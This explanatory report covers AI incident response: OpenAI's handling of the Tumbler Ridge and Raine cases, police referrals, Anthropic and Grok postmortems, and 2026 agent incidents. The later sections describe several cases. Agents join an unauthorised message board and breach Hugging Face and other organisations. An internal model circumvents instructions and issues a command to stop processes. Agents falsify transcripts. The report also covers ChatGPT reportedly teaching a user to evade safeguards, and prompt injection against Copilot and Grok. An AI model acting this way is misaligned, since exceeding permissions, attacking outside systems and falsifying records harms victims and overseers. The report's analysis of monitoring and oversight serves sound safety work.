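Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February 2026 and were disappointed by the meeting. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation. Two days after the meeting, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon, the minister for AI. Her letter includes both changes OpenAI had already made and new commitments, which are easy to confuse.

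| Change | Date in the letter | Later public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases | "Several months ago" | OpenAI repeated this in April and October 2026 |
| Staff can refer a user who hasn't stated a target, means and time | "Several months ago" | The April post describes it as current policy |
| Work with Canada on the criteria, and be more open about referrals | Promised on 26 February | One quarterly total so far, with regular reports due from early 2027 |
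| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | Promised | The April post doesn't mention any |
| Direct users to more local sources of help | Promised | The April post describes localised crisis resources |
| Get better at detecting banned users who return | Promised | The April post states the aim but gives no results |
| Periodically check the thresholds of the detection software | Promised | The April post gives no results |

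The first two changes were probably the most important, and they can't have been a response to the shooting, which happened only 16 days before the letter. O'Leary also wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. If so, months before Van Rootselaar attacked the school, the company had adopted a rule that covered her case, but it never went back and applied it to her.

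A developer that relaxes its threshold for referrals should immediately review the cases it narrowly rejected under the old one. There may be few enough to reread in a day. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff discussed their referral criteria using only about ten cases, according to Mint's summary of a second Wall Street Journal investigation.

OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the account also deserves some caution, because knowing the outcome changes how people read the June messages. The company could test the claim by mixing those messages with similar ones from users who never hurt anybody and asking experts who don't recognise the case which accounts they would refer.

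Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the promises. In April Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that the company's post on community safety, published a few days later, didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised. As the table shows, this allegation seems too broad for some of the reforms, but OpenAI has published little that would refute it for the police contacts and the detection of returning users. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler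 Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The federal government raised new questions that month, after a journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

### Adam Raine and the flagged messages

In Tumbler Ridge, people read the flagged messages and made the wrong decision. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI didn't intervene at all when their son's messages to ChatGPT were flagged. According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but OpenAI didn't end the conversations or alert his parents.

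According to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*, OpenAI has denied the allegations. In its answer to the court, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Both sets of numbers could be correct. Software can flag hundreds of messages, and the chatbot can recommend a crisis line after many of them, without any person learning that the same boy has been writing about suicide for months. Showing the crisis-line number again is unlikely to help a user who has seen it 100 times and is still describing plans to die, even though each reply might look acceptable on its own.

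A system that scores single messages will tend to miss this. A system that ranks accounts would put a teenager with 23 high-confidence flags near the top of the queue. The developer could also require a person to read the conversation after, say, three high-confidence flags in a week.

OpenAI has since added ways to involve other people. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their child's. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI said it could notify parents, and potentially the police, of signs of self-harm. Trained reviewers check for acute distress before a parent gets a message, and parents can't read the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

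Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree about how well the alerts work. Common Sense Media ran tests with more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts often came late or never. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports OpenAI's reply that linking two accounts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Notifications came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

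OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how long its alerts take to reach parents after the first flag. Human review presumably prevents some false alarms, but it also puts these cases in a queue, and a delay of hours may be too long for a suicidal teenager.

### The case against calling the police more often

Even after Tumbler Ridge, there are arguments against OpenAI reporting every user who describes violence. At the meeting in the summer of 2025, Mint reports, investigators pushed for many more referrals than the 15 to 30 the company typically made each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman's own view. OpenAI has also warned that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

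The queue figures partly support the lawyers. Under the strict threshold, reviewers read about 10,000 harmless conversations a week. If they misjudge just 1% of those and recognise 80% of the 60 dangerous ones, they pick out 100 harmless users and 48 dangerous ones. If the company reported them all to the police without further investigation, about two thirds of the people reported would be innocent, or about 5,200 innocent people a year.

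Even an accurate reading of someone's messages doesn't reveal what the person will do. Suppose that one in 1,000 users who write a certain kind of message would go on to attack someone, and that a police visit prevents one attack in five. The number of referrals needed to prevent one attack is:

1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.2) = 5,000

If one in 50 would attack, the number falls to 250. These figures are invented, and nobody at OpenAI can know the real ones with much confidence. But people who disagree about referrals often disagree about these quantities and about how much harm 4,999 unnecessary visits would do.

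Police involvement can cause serious harm. A visit from armed officers may be dangerous when the person is having a mental health crisis, and ChatGPT has users in countries where the police are a danger to the people they investigate. Some people also confide in a chatbot because they can't tell anyone else. A father with unwanted thoughts of hurting his baby may have an anxiety disorder and no intention of acting on them. If he thinks the police could read what he types, he may never ask for help, and the company will have no record that he was deterred.

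A case in Brazil shows how a referral can affect the person reported. OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the man spent 54 days in detention before the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He may have been about to commit a terrible crime. But his lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the company left out evidence needed to judge whether he was making plans or playing a part in a story that the chatbot was helping to write. A referral should include both sides of the conversation.

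Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* notes that others have used child safety to weaken privacy protections before, though it questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict as much as companies suggest. A monitoring system built to find murderers could later be used to find protesters, and users would have no way to tell.

These arguments are strongest against referring people in bulk based on what software flags. They are weaker in the cases OpenAI's staff disagreed about, because employees had already read those conversations in detail. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who role-played shootings at his school with ChatGPT for hours at a time. He uploaded a map of the school, pictures of himself holding a gun and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. The chatbot continued the role-play and advised him where to enter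 the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police.

I think the decision was a mistake given what the company knew then, even though the boy has not hurt anyone as far as employees know. He had named a real target and shown that he could get a weapon, so the chance of an attack was surely far higher than for a typical flagged user. The company could not check whether he meant it, but the police or his school could.

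For less extreme cases, a developer has options between silently banning the user and calling the police. It can end the chat, suspend the account or tell a parent, who may know whether there is a gun in the house. According to Constantin, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts since July 2026 when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

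OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At that rate it would make more than 800 a year, which is more than 26 times the top of the earlier range of 15 to 30. The comparison is rough because the earlier range comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and OpenAI may count referrals differently. ChatGPT may also have had more users. But a difference this large is hard to explain unless the company has become more willing to refer cases to the police.

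Whether the extra referrals prevent violence is much less clear. The company says they help disrupt violent plans, and it linked to two news reports as evidence, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report on bzh.life that draws on the German newspaper Bild, describes what seems to be the same Florida case, in which a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. The software flagged him, an employee read the messages and OpenAI told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun.

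That case shows the process working well, but it is one of more than 200. As Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't disclose how many referrals led to an arrest, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

Referrals are also separate from government requests to OpenAI, which have increased too. OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It received 146 in the first half of 2026. The authorities making these requests were already looking into a particular person, so the numbers don't measure how well OpenAI's own monitoring works.

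OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, and the first should appear in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing any particular figures. A count of referrals alone would be of little use, since a company could raise it by reporting more harmless people. Readers would also need to know how many flagged cases staff reviewed, how long each one waited, and how many referrals the police considered unfounded.

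The hardest number to obtain is how many people attacked someone after OpenAI flagged them and decided not to refer them. The company can count these people only by checking attackers' names against its old cases, including those it closed without a ban.

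## Turning a logged incident into a lasting fix

Once a developer has logged and triaged an incident, somebody has to repair it. Several teams usually share the work, and a case can stall whenever one of them hands it to the next, so one employee should own the incident from start to finish and chase the others. A large developer could divide the steps like this:

| Step | Owner | Record to keep | Usual way it fails |
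|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence | Triage lead | The conversation, the exact version and the settings | The company deletes the conversation before anyone opens the report |
| 2. Reproduce the failure | Product engineer | The prompts, the number of runs and the number of failures | The engineer tries once, sees a good answer and closes the case |
| 3. Estimate how many people it reached | Data analyst | The estimate, its range and the method | The analyst counts complaints instead of failures |
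| 4. Contain it | On-call engineer | What changed, when, and a date to review it | The temporary measure becomes permanent |
| 5. Find the cause | Investigator from another team | Each suspected cause and the test that confirmed it or ruled it out | The investigator stops at the first plausible explanation |
| 6. Change the model or product | Team responsible for the faulty part | The change, its version number and who approved it | The repair exposes another fault |
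| 7. Add a regression test | Testing team | Results on the old and new versions | The test covers only the reporter's exact words |
| 8. Check live use | Monitoring team | The failure rate before and after, with sample sizes | Nobody looks again |
| 9. Revise the rule | Head of safety | The old and new wording, and the reason | The new rule covers only the way the failure happened last time |
| 10. Answer the reporter | Triage lead | The message and any reply | Each team assumes that another has written |

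If the fault is still hurting people, containment comes first. The engineer should still take a minute to save the current prompt and settings, because a rollback can erase the evidence.

### The evidence an investigator needs

Suppose the nurse's complaint about ibuprofen and warfarin has reached an engineer. The engineer can see the conversation as her father saw it, but the model may have received something different. The product's software may have dropped the oldest messages to save space before passing the conversation on. In that case, the model never saw the word "warfarin", and retraining it would not fix the problem.

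Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that would settle such questions. They wrote about agents, but most of the list applies to chatbots too:

- **Activity logs** hold every input and output of the model and of the software around it. They include the system prompt, the user's messages, any web pages the model read, its written reasoning and its replies, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers.
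- **System records** give the exact model and product version and settings such as the random seed. A change log for each version covers training data, training methods and the surrounding software.
- **Tool records** show which tools an agent used, what it asked them to do, what came back and any errors.

With these records, the engineer can choose the right repair. If the software dropped the message about warfarin, the software needs fixing. If the model received the message and recommended ibuprofen anyway, it needs more training. If the man mentioned only "my blood tablets", the product could ask people what they take before it recommends a painkiller. The model's written reasoning may help distinguish these cases, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

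The developer may not keep the evidence for long. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policy. Advice to take ibuprofen is unlikely to count as a violation, so under a 30-day limit, the conversation would be gone if the complaint about it waited five weeks in a queue. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.

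Keeping every conversation for years would solve this but greatly reduce privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigating, and longer storage where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. In the nurse's case, automatically preserving the conversation when her report arrives would be enough.

Outsiders seldom see these records. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could identify likely causes from the public advisories, but they would have needed the activity logs and the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

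### From reproduction to a regression test

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer doesn't show that a complaint was mistaken. If a fault appears in 2% of replies and an engineer reruns the conversation 20 times, the chance of missing it every time is 0.98^20, or about 67%. By the rule of three, the engineer would need about 150 clean runs to conclude that the rate is below 2%. A case that nobody can reproduce should stay in the log as "not reproduced", in case a second report supplies the missing detail.

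To find the cause, engineers can remove one suspected factor at a time and rerun the test, a method called ablation. If the bad advice disappears when they delete one line of the system prompt, that line is at least part of the cause. They should also test combinations of lines, since two instructions that are harmless alone may cause harm together.

A regression test has to fail on the old version of the model and pass on the new one. If it passes on both, it can't detect the fault. For the warfarin case, testers could keep the original conversation and add 50 variants with other pairs of drugs and longer or shorter gaps between the messages. They should hide some of the variants from the engineers who retrain the model, or the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

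The company should tell the nurse what it changed and when. She has a reason to try the question again, so she may be the first to notice if the fix failed.

### One log, three success rates

Suppose a developer logs 200 incidents in a year, and an incident can reach each stage only after passing the one before.

| Stage | Incidents | Share of all 200 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
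| Logged | 200 | 100% | – |
| Triaged | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| Contained | 60 | 30% | 50% |
| Fixed | 30 | 15% | 50% |
| Given a regression test | 18 | 9% | 60% |
| Confirmed without recurrence after 90 days | 12 | 6% | 67% |

The company could truthfully say it "dealt with" 30% of incidents if it counted those it contained. The figure drops to 15% if only fixes count, and to 6% if only fixes proven to have lasted count. The company could also claim that two thirds of tested fixes held (12 of 18), but that would leave out the 182 incidents that never got a test.

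The 6% figure is the strictest, but it can be unfair. If the company made 10 of its 30 fixes within the past 90 days, nobody could have confirmed those yet. Of the 20 older fixes, 12 (60%) held. The log should show whether the other eight failed or nobody checked them, because a manager would respond differently to each.

The company also needs to know whether the 80 reports that nobody triaged are just spam and duplicates or include reports of someone in serious danger. A reviewer could read a random 20 of them in a morning. The company should break down its results by severity, because otherwise it could improve its figures by fixing 30 trivial faults and leaving the five most dangerous ones alone.

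Whether a fault has recurred depends on how the log describes it. Suppose a repaired chatbot no longer recommends ibuprofen to people on warfarin but now recommends aspirin, which also raises their risk of bleeding. The fault has recurred if the log entry reads "ignores a medicine mentioned earlier", but not if it reads "suggests ibuprofen with warfarin". The team should write the description before starting the repair, when nobody yet has a reason to prefer the narrower version.

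### Why complaints can fall when the fault remains

Suppose the chatbot makes the drug mistake 10,000 times in the month before a repair, and 0.4% of the mistakes lead to a report. The repair barely works, and in the following month users are also half as likely to report a mistake:

before: 10,000 × 0.004 = 40 reports

after: 9,000 × 0.002 = 18 reports

Reports fall by 55%, but mistakes fall by only 10%. People may stop reporting because nobody answered them the first time, or because they have stopped using the product. When Anthropic explained a decline in its coding tool, Claude Code, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and others said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Customers who have left can't report later faults, though these anecdotes don't show that fewer people sent reports afterwards.

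The developer can check by looking at complaints about faults it hasn't tried to fix. If those fell from 600 to 300 over the same period, people are probably reporting half as often. The drug mistake would then have produced about 20 reports even without a repair, and the actual count of 18 is only 10% lower. This assumes that reporting fell equally for every kind of fault, so it's safer to have pharmacists read another random sample of conversations and compare the failure rate with the rate they found before the repair.

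### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began telling Anthropic that Claude's answers had got worse. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.
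- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made Claude pick very unlikely words. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- In late August, new code triggered a bug that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic removed the code from the affected models between 4 and 12 September.

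The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. As a result, users' complaints seemed to contradict each other.

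Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault could spoil individual steps without changing the final score much. The results were also noisy. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because they had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. A dated list of every change, including routine ones, would have given them a starting point for investigating the complaints.

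Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects people who confide in Claude, but it kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Specific examples from users helped make up for this. User reports about another model, Claude Opus 3, led Anthropic to reverse the third change for that model too.

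That third fault also shows how a repair can go wrong. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which made the system slightly less efficient.

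By the time it published the postmortem, the company had also developed more sensitive evaluations and added a check for unexpected characters before new code goes live. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use, and to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. This was slightly early for customers on Amazon's cloud service, because the postmortem gives 18 September as the date by which the routing fix would reach them.

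### Claude Code declines again in 2026

Less than six months later, users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three new causes, all in products built on the model:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Users said it felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.
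- On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep most final responses under 100 words. Ablations with a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

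None of these repeats a cause from 2025, so a log that listed the three earlier bugs separately could still show them as fixed. But the delay in recognising the decline did recur. Early complaints again looked like normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Continuous evaluations of the underlying model service might not have helped, because the faults were elsewhere.

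The new promises fit the new causes more closely. Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, run broad evaluations on every change to its system prompt, and gradually release changes that might make Claude less capable. The company also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the bug that erased Claude's reasoning. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is a good way to check a proposed control, though one bug isn't enough to estimate how many others the reviewer would miss.

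Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately helped it find and fix the problems. In both years, the company itself linked user reports to particular fixes.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the system prompt without authorisation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, the company had blamed a former OpenAI employee for another prompt change that February.

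VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the three controls xAI promised. On 8 July, 55 days after the May incident, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies.

| Control promised in May | How it could have helped in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Stop employees changing the prompt without review | It could have blocked the unauthorised edit | A code update added old instructions to the prompt |
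| Publish system prompts for the public to check | Outsiders might have spotted the new instruction | A line that xAI blamed was missing from the published history |
| Have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock | Staff might have stopped the replies sooner | The update stayed active for about 16 hours |

The July details come from a statement xAI posted on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and a personal website has a longer unofficial copy, *Groks instructies*. The update went live about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It added outdated instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI used ablations to identify the lines responsible and found that they led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

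Reviewing prompt edits might not have stopped this, because the instructions came in through other code. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed that code. Publishing the prompts didn't help either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison noted that the published versions had never included the line about political correctness, and urged xAI to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

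The monitoring team should have helped regardless of the cause. According to the unofficial copy, xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a post from that day in which the company credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. In its statement, xAI doesn't explain what the monitoring team did overnight.

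The May controls therefore addressed too narrow a cause. In both months, harmful instructions reached Grok without an effective check on the complete prompt. Before any update goes live, software could assemble the full prompt, compare it with the last approved version and block the release unless someone has approved the changes. That would cover both an employee's edit and an old instruction hidden in other code, provided that nobody could bypass the check.

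xAI's repair in July included deleting the instructions and running simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Those simulations could serve as a regression test if xAI kept running them on later versions, but its statement doesn't make that clear. The company also said it had introduced new monitoring systems and pre-release procedures, without describing them. Later that month, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had put in place, and whether its tests had shown signs of antisemitism before either update.

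A related problem appeared within days. When asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 model searched the web and found a meme from the July incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The original instructions were gone, but the publicity about them had become a new source of the same bad answer. xAI changed the prompt to stop the model relying on outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). A regression test that replayed only the old threads would have missed this problem.

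Grok has since failed in other ways, including by producing sexualised images of real people, some of them children, which Masnick and Bode cover on Techdirt. An incident in August 2026 was more like the one in July 2025, because text written by users again shaped what Grok posted, although this time people asked it to repeat the words. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that people put false accusations and calls for violence in their X profiles, then got Grok to repeat them publicly. xAI had issued no formal explanation when the article appeared. Grok's own account of a "glitch" can't replace one, since a chatbot can invent an explanation just as ChatGPT invented its reports to OpenAI.

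Later that month, *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (The American Bazaar, 2026) described another fault, during which xAI said its services remained operational.

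## Responding when AI agents cause the incident

Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can complain about it. An AI agent, which acts through software tools, can harm people who have never used the product. There may be no user at all if the developer was running the agent in an internal test.

The nurse's hospital might ask an agent to collect public figures on bleeding among people who take warfarin. If a statistics website refused one of the agent's requests, the agent might find another way in. The hospital would get its figures and have no reason to complain. The website's staff might notice something odd, but they couldn't tell which company's model was responsible or whether a person was directing it. An OpenAI agent did much the same to an Australian government website in June 2026.

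### When the first report comes from the victim

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, publicly disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI's security software raised an alert three days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been.

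A form designed for users is little help to a victim like this. It may ask for the model's name and version, which the owner of a hacked website can't know. The owner can supply the time of each strange request, the network address it came from and a copy of its contents. The developer can then search its records for an agent that sent those requests. The developer also needs someone on duty with the authority to stop the agent, since an attack can spread while the report waits in a queue.

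### What an action log can show

Monitoring software can compare an agent's action log, which records its tool use, with the agent's task and permissions. It should raise an alert if the agent uses a password that nobody gave it, but normally not if the agent reads a public page.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that when an agent works for hours or days, every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Checking one action at a time can miss this, so the company built a monitor that reads the entire session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

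A false alarm about an AI agent usually does far less harm than one about a violent user, because the developer pauses a computing job instead of sending police to someone's home. To use invented figures, if a pause costs $200 and would prevent a $2 million breach, pausing is worthwhile as long as more than one alert in 10,000 is real. A developer can therefore be justified in stopping an agent on weak evidence.

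Agents may also tamper with the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. A developer should therefore keep a second record that the agent can't change and compare it with the first.

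OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that models write before they act, but this may become less useful. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour. As written reasoning becomes less informative, the record of what the agent did matters more.

### Six cases from 2026

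Where a company hasn't said exactly when it learned of a case, the table gives the latest date by which it must have known.

| Case | Date of event | Who noticed | Developer knew | Public disclosure | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | By about June | OpenAI staff | Weeks before 20 July | 20 July | Containment: paused access. Lasting: new tests, whole-session monitoring |
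| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Warning signs in late May; link found 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July | Containment: stopped tests, paused training. Lasting: required monitoring, stronger isolation, 30-minute pause rule |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | September | Containment: Services Australia began securing the portal. Lasting: added monitoring, promise of immediate reporting |
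| German wiki | About two months, including June | The wiki's moderators | Weeks before September, according to unnamed employees | By 7 September | Containment: activity stopped. Lasting: promised disclosure framework |
| Anthropic's breaches during tests | From April | Anthropic, though who saw them first is unclear | By 30 July | 30 July | Containment: halted external cyber tests, paused riskier training |
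| OpenAI's September training incident | 20 September | OpenAI | 20 September | By 25 September | Containment: 11-day pause. Lasting: internet access barred, flaws repaired |

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at least 13 weeks after the first one and nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

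In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber tests and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Those steps limited the danger, but they don't show that Anthropic had corrected the test settings. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic hacking incident in September, which counts against the pause only if the incident happened afterwards. Meta also disclosed a similar hack, according to tbreak.

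### The internal model that OpenAI paused and restored

OpenAI's account of its long-running internal model is the most hopeful of these cases. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model instead followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already used the idea and several later records in the project cited it, so pausing the model could no longer make the results private.

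OpenAI suspended access to the model to contain the incident. It also made lasting changes by turning the model's failures into new tests, training the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and adding the monitor that reads whole sessions.

Before restoring limited access, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misbehaviour the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. Reviewers should rate such an action by the harm it could have done, because a similar command may succeed next time.

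On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That could be true of this model's internal use, but on the same day the company linked other agents to the Hugging Face attack. That attack began in cybersecurity tests to which OpenAI had not yet extended the reasoning monitors it used elsewhere.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

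The tests that led to the Hugging Face breach measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but ran them without many of the safeguards in its products. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services.

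OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out a shared software service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and by 8 July agents had created another message board.

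In July, OpenAI repaired the service but did not correct the agents' behaviour. Rebuilding the service also cleared the old message board, destroying useful evidence unless someone had saved a copy. If staff had logged the May observation as "agents communicating without permission", the July responders might have found it by searching for the behaviour. A log organised only by the name of the broken service would make that search harder.

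The tests also gave many agents tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Removing broken tasks before a test could eliminate much of the pressure to cheat. OpenAI is also training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task can't be done. OpenAI needs both changes because the tests will still include very hard tasks.

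### What OpenAI changed after the breach

OpenAI immediately stopped the tests and restricted access to the internal model that had driven most of the attack. It also paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code. For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed individual jobs before restarting them, and many had to wait for more secure environments.

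The lasting changes included stronger isolation and clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. If responders receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the comparison is too favourable. A fairer test would use incidents that the engineers hadn't studied.

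Agents may stay active for some time even when an alert works. tbreak gives a target of 30 minutes for the monitor to raise an alert. If staff take another 30 minutes to assess it, an hour could pass before they stop the agents. During the Hugging Face incident, agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or over 500 an hour on average. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

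### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and joined them under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

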